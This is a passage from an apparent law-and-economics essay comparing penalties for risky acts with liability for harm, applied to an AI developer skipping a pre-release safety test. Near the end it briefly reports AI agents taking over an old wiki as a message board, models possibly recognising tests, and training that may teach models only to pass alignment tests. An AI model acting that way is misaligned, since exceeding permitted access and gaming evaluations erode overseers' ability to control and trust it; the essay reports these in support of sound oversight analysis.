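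Courts can judge the danger of a gunshot more easily than that of most acts that cause no harm. Shavell notes that the law tends not to punish acts with a small expected harm, such as carrying a concealed pocket knife or taking the first steps towards a crime. This limits how often the law penalises people who posed little danger.

A purely act-based rule would give the same sentence for attempted murder as for murder. That would remove marginal deterrence, because a gunman who had missed would face no extra punishment for firing again.

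### Six conditions that favour waiting for harm

Garoupa and Obidzinski concluded that harm-based sanctions are more efficient under six conditions. All six are reasonable, but most hold only within limits.

1. *It is important to acquire information about the act.* As the safety test showed, this favours harm-based sanctions only if the actor can pay for the harm and the court doesn't charge much more to people who knew of the danger.
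2. *Efforts to avoid harm are worthwhile.* This favours harm-based sanctions whenever officials can't specify or check the precautions. It fails for an owner whose assets are less than the harm would be even after those efforts.
3. *Few actors are judgment-proof.* Large companies satisfy this condition for ordinary accidents but not for disasters.
4. *Punishment is especially costly.* Harm-based sanctions punish fewer people, which saves money on hearings. They may not save anything on prisons, because the sentences have to be longer. Imprisoning 500 people for one year each takes as many years of prison as imprisoning 50 people for ten.
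5. *The law is expensive or difficult to change.* A list of forbidden acts goes out of date when technology changes, while a duty to pay for harm applies to new acts automatically. A harm-based sanction still needs revising if it becomes easier or harder to find out who caused the harm.
6. *Potential offenders know more than the government about the harm, on average.* This holds for the exposed live wire but not for the insecticide that only the state knows to be dangerous.

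A disagreement about q is not enough to meet the sixth condition, because the government in Langlais and Obidzinski's model can offset it by adjusting the payment for harm. But Langlais and Obidzinski judge the outcome by the government's own estimate. If people's estimates are more accurate, the government sets both sanctions to achieve the wrong level of deterrence. It would do better to charge people for the actual harm and let them use their own knowledge.

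Unlike the factors on the list, risk aversion tends to favor act-based sanctions. Polinsky and Shavell note that risk-averse people are generally better off under them because the penalties are smaller.

### A checklist for choosing the trigger

No single factor decides whether it is better to punish risky acts or the harm they cause, and how much some factors matter depends on others. For example, a large number of potential cases is a much weaker objection to punishing acts if checks are cheap and offenders can afford a higher fine.

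| Factor | Trigger it favours | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | Act | The harm could exceed the actor's assets, and d(act) is greater than q × d(harm) |
| Knowledge of the risk | Harm if the actor knows more, act if the authority does | The danger depends on local details, or only the authority has tested for it |
| Number of cases | Harm | The act is common, rarely does harm and needs a hearing to judge |
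| Ease of checking | Act | An inspector can settle the matter on the spot |
| Tracing the harm | Act if tracing is difficult | The harm appears late or has many possible causes |
| Mistaken penalties | Harm, if its cause is clear | Most inspected acts are safe but look like dangerous ones |
| Limiting the damage | Harm | The actor can still reduce the harm after the act, and could pay for what remains |
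| Concealment | Whichever event is harder to hide | People can cheaply destroy records, flee or blame someone else |
| Learning about the danger | Harm, if knowledge doesn't raise the payment | A test could change the actor's decision |
| Self-reporting | Act | Officials would otherwise have to search for offenders at random |
| Changing technology | Harm | Lawmakers would have to keep revising a list of forbidden acts |
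| Risk aversion | Act | A rare, large payment would frighten people away from worthwhile activities |

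## Combining penalties for acts with liability for harm

Most legal systems both penalize risky acts and impose liability for harm. A drug company must test a new medicine before selling it, and must also pay if the medicine later injures patients. Zoning rules can keep a dusty cement plant away from a hospital, while nuisance law makes the plant's owner pay for harm to neighbours. Kolstad and colleagues gave both examples in 1987 and pointed out that economists had little to say about such combinations. Economists usually treated regulation and liability as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run.

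Shavell was the main exception. His 1984 model offers an explanation for why, under American law, firms that comply with a regulation can generally still be liable for harm, and why regulations tend to require only a minimum level of care.

### Why liability allows a lower standard

In the model, the regulator must set one standard of care for everyone. If actors are also liable for harm, each takes the care the standard requires or the care liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The standard then affects only the less dangerous actors, because liability gives the others reason to exceed it.

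Without liability, lowering the standard would save the safest actors money, but the most dangerous ones would also take less care. Liability stops the most dangerous actors from cutting back, so the regulator can set a lower standard. The best standard is then the ideal level of care for the average risk among the actors it affects, rather than among all actors.

This is the usual result in Shavell's Proposition 4, with two exceptions. If actors' assets or the chance of a lawsuit is low enough, liability doesn't lead anyone to exceed the standard, which should then be as high as it would be without liability. If victims always sue and actors can always pay, liability produces ideal care without any standard. It follows (Proposition 5) that regulation alone is best when liability is very weak, liability alone is best when it works perfectly, and using both is best in between.

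In Shavell's numerical example, where actors could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, the best standard without liability required about $86 of care. The next table shows the best standard when combined with liability.

| Assets | Chance of being sued | Best standard alongside liability | Actors whom the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
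| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those who could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86 | Everyone |

The $76 standard is the ideal care for an actor who could cause $20,000 of harm, the average harm among the actors the standard affects. When actors have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, liability never induces more than about $80 of care, so it adds nothing to the $86 standard.

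The gains from combining a standard with liability can be very small. Shavell's formulas imply that adding the $70 standard to liability saves society about a tenth of a cent per actor, and adding the $76 standard saves about 13 cents. The model ignores administrative costs, so even the $76 standard is worthwhile only if enforcing it costs less than about 13 cents per actor. Shavell acknowledged that random checks could keep that cost down.

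A standard is more useful if the regulator knows about a danger that actors underestimate. In the version of the example where only the regulator knows the shared part of the harm, actors expect that part to be $10,000 on average. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the shared part is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is zero, there should be no standard, because actors overestimate the harm and so are already careful enough.

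Shavell noted that the analysis would be essentially the same if some actors could operate without meeting the standard, as they can when an authority enforces it through occasional checks and fines.

### When firms can't predict what a court will require

Shavell's case for combining penalties with liability depends on some actors escaping lawsuits or being unable to pay. Kolstad and colleagues found another reason to combine them, which applies even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. They studied negligence and assumed that the firm doesn't know exactly how much care the court will require.

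This uncertainty gives the firm less reason to prevent harm, because it may escape liability even if it was careless. But it also gives the firm a reason to take more care than it should, because extra care lowers its chance of being found negligent.

In the running example, a precaution costing 30 reduces the expected harm from 100 to 50. Suppose the firm could also choose a cheaper precaution costing 10 or a more thorough one costing 40.

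| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Fairly predictable court: chance of liability | Firm's expected cost | Unpredictable court: chance of liability | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 85 | 90% | 77.50 | 55% | 51.25 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 50% | 55.00 | 50% | 55.00 |
| 40 | 45 | 85 | 10% | 44.50 | 45% | 60.25 |

Society does best if the firm spends 30. Under the fairly predictable court, the firm spends 40, because the extra 10 almost eliminates its chance of being held liable. Under the unpredictable court, it spends only 10, because spending more would hardly change its chance of being held liable. Kolstad and colleagues proved that firms generally take too much care when they are slightly uncertain about the legal standard and too little when they are very uncertain. Firms also take too little care if they expect courts to be lenient enough.

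Adding a regulatory minimum always increases care in this model, so it helps only if firms would otherwise take too little. The minimum should also be lower than the ideal level of care. Firms assume that a court will never require less than the regulation does, so the minimum makes them expect a stricter court, and they exceed the minimum to be safe. If the minimum were set at the ideal level, they would take too much care. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledged that the result depends on exactly how firms revise their expectations.

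They thought uncertainty about the legal standard would be greatest for new technologies, such as genetic engineering at the time, and small for familiar risks, such as car accidents. Their argument for adding regulation is therefore stronger for new technologies.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the proof. Kolstad and colleagues had calculated a firm's expected payment by multiplying the average harm by the chance of being found negligent. But courts in the model require more care when the harm is greater, so firms are more likely to be liable when damages are high. Suppose an accident is equally likely to cause harm of 500 or 1,500, and the firm has taken enough care only for the smaller harm. The original formula gives an expected payment of 500 per accident, which is half the average harm of 1,000. But the firm pays 1,500 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected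 payment is 750.

Ewerhart and Schmitz repaired the proof by also assuming that the court sets damages at the average harm instead of the actual harm, and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the facts that determine the court's standard. They called these assumptions mild, although the first departs from ordinary liability.

### When some actors are richer than others

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected to both earlier explanations. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulation alone can always produce the ideal level of care, so liability is unnecessary. Shavell's explanation requires courts to keep awarding too little in damages, even though a court could, for example, double the damages for those held liable if half of all injurers escape.

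Shavell suggested that higher damages would leave his results essentially unchanged. Schmitz proved that higher damages remove the case for combining a standard with liability if all actors have the same wealth. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, doubling the damages leads everyone who could cause up to $30,000 of harm to take ideal care. More dangerous actors take the same care as someone who could cause $30,000 of harm, which is about $80 in Shavell's example. A standard below $80 would only force some of the safer actors to take too much care, while a standard above $80 would determine everyone's care and liability would have no effect.

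Using a standard and liability together can still help if wealth varies. Poor actors need a standard because they can't pay for the harm they cause, while liability works better for rich ones because it lets them match their care to their own risk. Schmitz showed that using both is best when liability would work better for the rich, a standard would work better for the poor, and there are enough poor actors. The standard should again be lower than if it were used alone, because it makes some rich actors take too much care.

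If the authority could set a different standard for each level of wealth, it would regulate only the poorer actors and rely on liability for the richer ones, so no actor would need both. Schmitz noted that such a rule might violate the principle of equal protection under the law. Where courts award only the actual harm, regardless of how many injurers escape liability, his argument doesn't apply and Shavell's original argument still holds.

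D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found another reason for combining regulation with liability, one that doesn't depend on wealth. When victims can affect their own exposure to the risk but are only partly compensated, for instance because the harm is death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient. Adding regulation can let courts apply a higher and more efficient standard of care. The regulatory standard should be lower than the one courts apply.

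### Reducing liability for firms that comply

In the models so far, a firm that meets the regulatory standard still faces full liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that compliance should sometimes reduce or remove that liability, because courts make mistakes and the risk of paying for them keeps useful firms from operating.

Suppose unsafe firms have a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and a precaution costing 30 would reduce that chance to 5%. Safe firms have a 2% chance with or without the precaution. After an accident, a court can tell whether the firm took the precaution but not always whether it needed to. The court recognises 80% of unsafe firms and mistakes 40% of safe firms for unsafe ones.

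Damages of 375 are just enough to make unsafe firms take the precaution, because without it they would expect to pay 30 (10% × 80% × 375). Safe firms then expect to pay 3 because of the court's errors (2% × 40% × 375). A safe firm that would otherwise make a profit of only 2 therefore stays out of business, even if its product is worth far more to society.

A regulator can help by judging in advance which firms are safe and lowering the damages those firms would face. But it will sometimes clear unsafe firms by mistake, and they then won't take the precaution and will each cause expected harm of 100. If the activity is worth 150 to society, these firms still do more good than harm, so every firm the regulator clears should be immune from liability. If the activity is worth 90, they do more harm than good. Damages should then fall only to 250, low enough to keep the least profitable safe firm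 in business but high enough to discourage some unsafe ones.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity from liability might be justified for vaccines and other medical innovations but not for aircraft maintenance. Their argument requires a reasonably accurate regulator and an activity that benefits society more than it benefits the firm. If firms received the full benefit of what they do, strict liability alone would be enough.

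Schwartzstein and Shleifer, like Kolstad and colleagues, assume that courts are unpredictable. But Kolstad and colleagues use regulation to make firms more careful, while Schwartzstein and Shleifer use it to reassure safe firms. They found that fining firms for missing precautions when no accident has occurred would be a mistake, because it would expose safe firms to more penalties they don't deserve. However, firms in their model can always pay what they owe, which removes the main argument for act-based sanctions.

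### Suing over exposure to a risk

A private lawsuit can also penalise someone for creating a risk. A person who has breathed in a toxic chemical usually can't sue for an illness until it develops, which may take decades. Some legal scholars would let victims sue for the expected harm as soon as they are exposed. Someone with a 10% chance of an illness that would cost them 1,000 could then claim 100. Rosenberg argued in the *New York University Law Review* that deterrence is the strongest justification for such claims, and that bringing them collectively would strengthen it.

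Exposure suits, which people bring before they fall ill, improve deterrence if the firm might disappear before anyone falls ill, or if victims might by then be unable to prove what caused the illness. The usual objection is that these suits would lead to many more lawsuits and a rush to claim the firm's assets. Miceli and Segerson (2004) examined this objection in *Do Exposure Suits Produce a "Race to File"?* for firms that could go bankrupt only from the claims themselves.

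Victims who expect full payment prefer to wait to see whether they fall ill before suing. If a lawsuit costs 20 and a person has a 10% chance of an illness that causes 1,000 in harm, suing immediately for the expected harm of 100 gains them 80. Waiting gains them 98 on average, because they pay for a lawsuit only if they fall ill. But they may sue early if they think other victims will take the firm's money first.

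If the firm can't pay everyone who becomes ill, some victims always race to sue, but people with only a small chance of illness don't find it worthwhile. If the firm can pay everyone, it is always possible for all victims to wait, which is the best outcome for them. But a race may still start if they expect one, as in a bank run, and bankrupt a firm that would otherwise have survived.

In this model, exposure suits never make firms less careful. They make a firm more careful only if they cause a bankruptcy that would not otherwise have happened, because a firm that would lose everything to illness claims anyway has no more to lose from exposure claims. The total number of lawsuits can rise, but it can also fall, because early claims may leave too little money for later victims to bother suing.

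This differs from the earlier result that act-based sanctions can deter actors who couldn't pay for the harm, because Miceli and Segerson studied mass exposure, in which the number of illnesses is predictable. If 10,000 people each have a 10% chance of losing 1,000, their exposure claims and the eventual illness claims both total 1,000,000. A firm with assets of 500,000 can't pay either amount. Charging for the risk makes payment more affordable when the whole harm is unlikely to happen, as with a 1% chance of a single disaster.

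### Setting the fine when the actor also expects to pay for harm

If an authority fines an actor for the full expected harm of an act and a court may also make the actor pay for the harm itself, the combined penalty is too high. In the running example, the act has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. If the actor can pay in full but has only a 40% chance of being held liable when harm occurs, the expected liability is 40. Adding an average fine of 100 brings the total to 140, which deters people whose gains are between 100 and 140. Among 1,000 people with gains spread evenly from 0 to 200, 200 are in that range, and society loses 4,000 by stopping them.

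The fine should cover only the expected harm that liability misses:

**Fine for the act = (qh − expected liability) / d(act)**

Under strict liability, the expected liability is q × d(harm) × h, or q × d(harm) × y if the actor's assets, y, are less than the harm. In the example, if the authority detects half of all acts, the fine should be (100 − 40) / 0.5 = 120. Without liability, it would be 100 / 0.5 = 200.

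If the same actor had assets of only 600, its expected liability would be 24, and the formula would give a fine of 152. The fine should be slightly higher, about 158, because paying it leaves the actor with less money to pay for any harm.

The formula extends a result in Shavell's 2010 paper on taxes and liability. Shavell found that people who cause harm and are sued should pay for all of it, and that a tax should make up only for those who escape a lawsuit. Relying less on liability and more on the tax would be worse, because liability makes dangerous actors pay more than safe ones and rewards precautions that the authority can't see.

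The next table uses the same two groups as before, one with a 5% chance of causing harm and the other with a 15% chance, and the authority still can't tell them apart. Everyone can pay, and courts hold 40% of those who cause harm liable.

| Policy | Safer people expect to pay | More dangerous people expect to pay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 20 | 60 | 20,000 |
| Fine alone (average of 100) | 100 | 100 | 25,000 |
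| Liability plus a fine (average of 60) | 80 | 120 | 29,000 |
| Ideal | 50 | 150 | 31,250 |

The combination does better than either penalty alone, although it still charges safer people too much and more dangerous people too little.

The authority also has to consider how liability changes behaviour. If the chance of being held liable in the original example rose from 40% to 70%, the precaution costing 30 would save the actor 35 in expected liability, so the actor would take it. The expected harm would then be 50 and the expected liability 35, leaving 15 for the fine to cover. If the authority detects half of all acts, the correct fine would be 30. An authority that still assumed an expected harm of 100 would charge 60, twice as much as it should.

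## Working out a penalty for an AI developer

A developer that skips a safety test before releasing a model may gain a great deal and harm nobody. The following example applies the earlier formulas to that decision, using invented figures.

Suppose the developer gains $300 million (b) by skipping the test, mainly because it can release the model sooner. Skipping the test raises the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point (q), and the disaster would do $200 billion (h) of harm. The developer has $50 billion (y) of assets at risk. If the disaster happens, the chance that a court traces it to the developer and penalises it, d(harm), is 50%.

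The expected harm from skipping the test is 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion. That is more than three times the gain from skipping it, so the developer should run the test. But the developer would pay at most $50 billion, and only in half of disasters, so skipping the test adds $125 million to its expected liability (0.5% × 50% × $50 billion). This is less than the gain, so the developer skips the test. Liability would deter the developer only if it had more than $120 billion to lose.

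Now suppose an authority fines developers for skipping the test and detects 40% of those that do.

| Aim of the fine | Calculation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expected harm | $1 billion / 0.4 | $2.5 billion |
| Just remove the gain | $300 million / 0.4 | $750 million |
| Match the expected harm that liability misses | ($1 billion − $125 million) / 0.4 | about $2.2 billion |
| Just remove the gain that liability leaves | ($300 million − $125 million) / 0.4 | about $440 million |

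The developer could pay any of these fines. As before, the two that just remove the gain work only if the authority hasn't underestimated that gain.

### When the added risk is ten times smaller

If skipping the test adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the expected harm falls to $100 million. Skipping it then leaves society $200 million better off, and the right fine is $250 million. If the authority still charges $2.5 billion, or anything above $750 million, the developer will run a test that costs more than it is worth.

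The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Liability alone deters the developer if the input is | Skipping the test is worthwhile for society if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (b) | $300 million | below $125 million | above $1 billion |
| Added risk (q) | 0.5 points | above 1.2 points | below 0.15 points |
| Harm (h) | $200 billion | no value is enough | below $60 billion |
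| Assets at risk (y) | $50 billion | above $120 billion | no effect |
| Chance of a penalty for harm, d(harm) | 50% | no value is enough | no effect |

The gain, the added risk and the size of the harm determine whether the developer should run the test. Whether liability leads it to run the test depends mostly on the added risk and the developer's assets. Always tracing the harm to the developer would not be enough by itself, because with an added risk of 0.5% and assets of $50 billion, the developer would expect to pay only $250 million.

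The calculation also assumes that the developer's gain is a gain to society. If $200 million of that gain were profit taken from rival developers, society would gain only $100 million from the earlier release. At the lower level of risk, society would then break even if the developer skipped the test.

### What shareholders could lose and victims could collect

At least one leading developer has more than the $50 billion in assets assumed in the example. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand. With that much at risk, the developer in the example would expect to pay about $328 million for skipping the test, just enough to deter it.

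That margin is thin, and other creditors may have claims on the money. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a developer went bankrupt with $131 billion, owing $200 billion to victims and $100 billion to suppliers whose claims rank equally, the victims would collect about $87 billion. The owners would still lose the whole $131 billion. Victims may therefore collect much less than the amount that deters the owners.

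Shareholders have far more at stake than the cash. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. Most of such a value comes from expected future profits, which victims can't seize directly. A company that kept its value after a disaster could sell new shares and pay the full $200 billion. It would then expect to pay $500 million for skipping the test, so it would run the test.

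A disaster might instead destroy the company's value, because customers left or governments shut it down. Victims would then collect little beyond the remaining cash, but shareholders would lose almost everything. If that happened whenever someone traced the disaster to the company, skipping the test would cost shareholders $2.4 billion on average, eight times the gain. Shareholders in the most valuable developers therefore have good reason to avoid a disaster of this size and likelihood, even if victims would get little compensation.

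This reasoning fails for rarer and larger disasters. Suppose skipping the test adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is still $1 billion, but a company worth $965 billion would expect to lose only about $48 million. In the worst cases, there might be no court left to impose a penalty. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

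A high valuation can also overstate how much a developer stands to lose. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Much of that value comes from rockets and satellites. That part of the value adds to deterrence only if courts can make SpaceX pay for harm caused by its AI business.

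Anthropic's accounts also give a rough idea of how large the gain from skipping a test might be. Mowshowitz reported revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $140 million of profit a week. A gain of $300 million would equal about two weeks' profit for the whole company. Delaying one model would put only part of that profit at risk, but losing customers to a rival could cost more. The company's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year is a poor guide to its ability to pay a penalty. According to Mowshowitz, the loss arose because the rising share price increased the recorded value of notes that investors held, while cash flow was positive.

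The formulas treat a company as a single actor that wants to keep its money, but the people who decide whether to run a test may have other motives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that will give a company set up by the founders 50.1% of the general stockholder vote but no economic rights. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' interests against a public benefit purpose. Its directors might therefore run a test that loses money, or skip one for reasons that a fine doesn't change.

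### How much insurers would cover

Insurance adds very little to what developers could pay for a disaster. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.15% of the harm in the example. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry lacked the capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. Insurers particularly fear a single mistake that leads to many claims at once.

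Ordinary business policies might cover some smaller claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that a general liability policy, for example, might cover an injury caused by an AI agent built into a physical product, but it treats catastrophic risks separately. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

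Small policies also do little to encourage testing. An insurer that covered the full $200 billion and could see whether the developer ran the test would charge about $500 million more if the developer skipped it. That would make the test worthwhile. With a $300 million policy, the extra premium would be only $750,000.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Its proposal, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, resembles the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could do. A backstop would help victims, but a developer whose own payments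 stopped at a low cap would have less reason to test its models.

### Estimating the added risk

Developers and outside experts can't yet estimate the risk precisely enough to calculate a fine from it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words, calling the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) "low". In the example, a tenfold difference in the added risk changes the right fine from $250 million to $2.5 billion, and a word like "low" could easily cover that range. The rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, but nobody could convert that change into dollars.

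METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim about misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but put this down mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

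Greater access to evidence did not remove the uncertainty about risk. METR studied extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with the danger of AI speeding up research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A court or authority would need access to that evidence to check METR's conclusion.

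Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still at an early stage, and that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

A fine for skipping a test requires an even more specific estimate. The authority needs to know how much risk the missing test adds, whereas these reports mostly assess how much risk there is overall. The 0.5 points in the example could come from three guesses:

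- There is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw.
- The test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, in which case the developer fixes it.
- A flaw that nobody fixes has a 20% chance of causing the disaster.

Multiplying the three gives 0.5%. If the test would find only 5% of flaws, the added risk falls to 0.05% and the test is no longer worth its cost. A fine for skipping such a weak test would also be less useful, and weak tests are a realistic worry. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

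The authority can still decide whether to require the test without a precise estimate of the added risk. Suppose it knows only that the added risk is either 0.5 or 0.05 points. Letting the developer skip the test loses $700 million if the higher figure is right, while requiring the test loses $200 million if the lower figure is right. The authority should therefore require the test if it thinks the higher figure has more than a 22% chance of being right.

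Once it has made that decision, it can base the fine on the developer's gain, which it can estimate from company accounts much more easily than it can estimate the chance of a disaster. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $750 million by enough to allow for mistakes about the gain.

### Detecting a skipped test

The 40% detection rate is also a guess, and the true rate depends heavily on what the law requires. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a test report, but checking whether it ran the test properly requires access to its records. Whether it was reasonable to release the model after seeing the results is a matter of judgement, and METR's reviews show that this judgement can be uncertain even with good access.

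The next table compares three duties, using invented detection and error rates. It assumes that breaking any one duty adds $1 billion of expected harm.

| Duty | Violators fined | Compliant developers fined by mistake | Fine that matches the expected harm | Average cost to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a test report | 95% | 0% | about $1.05 billion | 0 |
| Run the test | 40% | 0% | $2.5 billion | 0 |
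| Release the model only if it is reasonably safe | 40% | 10% | about $3.3 billion | about $330 million |

Under the third duty, careful developers would expect to pay about $330 million per release and might hold back models worth releasing. The first duty avoids this problem, but a developer could satisfy it by publishing the results of a poor test. Kierans and colleagues point out that checking the quality of tests currently falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire.

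Compliance with a duty to report incidents is easy to check only after someone outside the company learns of the incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. An authority that relied on public information would not have detected the incident during that time.

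Sometimes the developer doesn't know about the breach either. Anthropic's August report disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A large fine for such a gap would encourage developers to check their filters more often, but also to keep quiet about any gaps they found. This is a strong case for the lower penalties for self-reporting discussed earlier.

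In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that liability for harm also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and calls for regulation that acts before harm occurs.

Suppose, in the example, that the chance of disaster is 1% with the test and 1.5% without it. The test also produces records that help victims prove their case, which raises the chance of a penalty after a disaster from 50% to 80%. The test then cuts the risk of disaster by a third but raises the developer's expected liability from $375 million to $400 million.

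### Economic models of AI regulation

Economists have begun to build formal models of AI regulation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes disagreement about the risk. Its main model puts no limit on what a developer can pay, so liability can fail in the model even when the developer has enough assets to cover the harm.

The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its algorithm to everyone or to a limited group of users. The economists call the limited release beta testing, and it may reveal how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, the developer can release the algorithm more widely or withdraw it. The harm to others grows with the number of users, and the developer is more optimistic about the risk than society is.

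Without regulation, the developer ignores most of the harm to others and releases the algorithm too widely. Making it pay for all the harm it causes solves the problem completely if the developer and society agree about the risk. If the developer is too optimistic, it expects to pay too little. In the running example, a developer that could pay the full $200 billion and was certain to be caught would still skip the test if it thought skipping it added only 0.1 percentage points of risk, because it would expect to pay only $200 million.

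A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the expected harm does better, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that it must still account for the developer's beliefs. One reason is that the developer may suffer some of the harm itself. Another is that an optimistic developer expects to release the algorithm later, so it values the information from beta testing too highly and tests on too many people. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they will pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax.

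This objection matters less when the penalty is a fixed fine for skipping one required test. A developer that faces an average fine of $1 billion will run a test costing $300 million, whatever it thinks about the risk. The objection is stronger when a regulator uses taxes to influence how many people take part in a test.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose two stages of approval instead. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires a limited one. After a limited release, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm to everyone or must withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

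Suppose that in each period an algorithm would bring $10 billion of benefits, but would also do $200 billion of harm if it were dangerous. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 10%, so a full release would lose $10 billion on average in the first period. Releasing it to 1% of users would lose only $100 million and might show whether it was safe. A developer that put the chance of danger at 2% would expect to gain $6 billion from a full release, even if it had to pay for all the harm. The regulator would therefore have to insist on the limited release.

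Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

The economists' recommendation has changed. In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient. When testing was cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even if developers had limited liability. The earlier result is closer to the running example, in which the developer can't pay for the whole harm and a fine makes it run the test, while the newer result is more relevant to a rich developer that underestimates the danger.

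Two-stage approval also depends heavily on how well the regulator judges risk. The model measures outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that overestimates the risk will block useful algorithms while appearing to achieve the best result. The case for a limited release is weaker if harm doesn't grow with the number of users. One malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster, and a year of safe use by 1% of customers would reveal little about the risk of such a rare event.

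Other models lead to different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about learning. As Guerreiro and colleagues describe them, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favours delay. Gans (2024) assumes that people learn by using the technology, which can favour faster adoption if they can later reverse it.

Regulators also have to decide which company to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. It suggests that weak regulation can backfire. A fine aimed at the wrong company could therefore fail even if the regulator correctly estimated the gain, the harm and the chance of detection.

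Much also depends on whether a developer can undo a release. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. For a downloaded model, the second stage of approval comes too late, so the authority has to rely on what it knew about the risk before the release.

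## What AI laws and bills penalise

A fine of more than $750 million would have made the developer in the example run its safety test. No American law aimed at frontier developers sets a fine anywhere near that large, and none directly penalises skipping a test. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), but these cover subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased hiring software. Only a few set penalties for the companies that train the most capable models.

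### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

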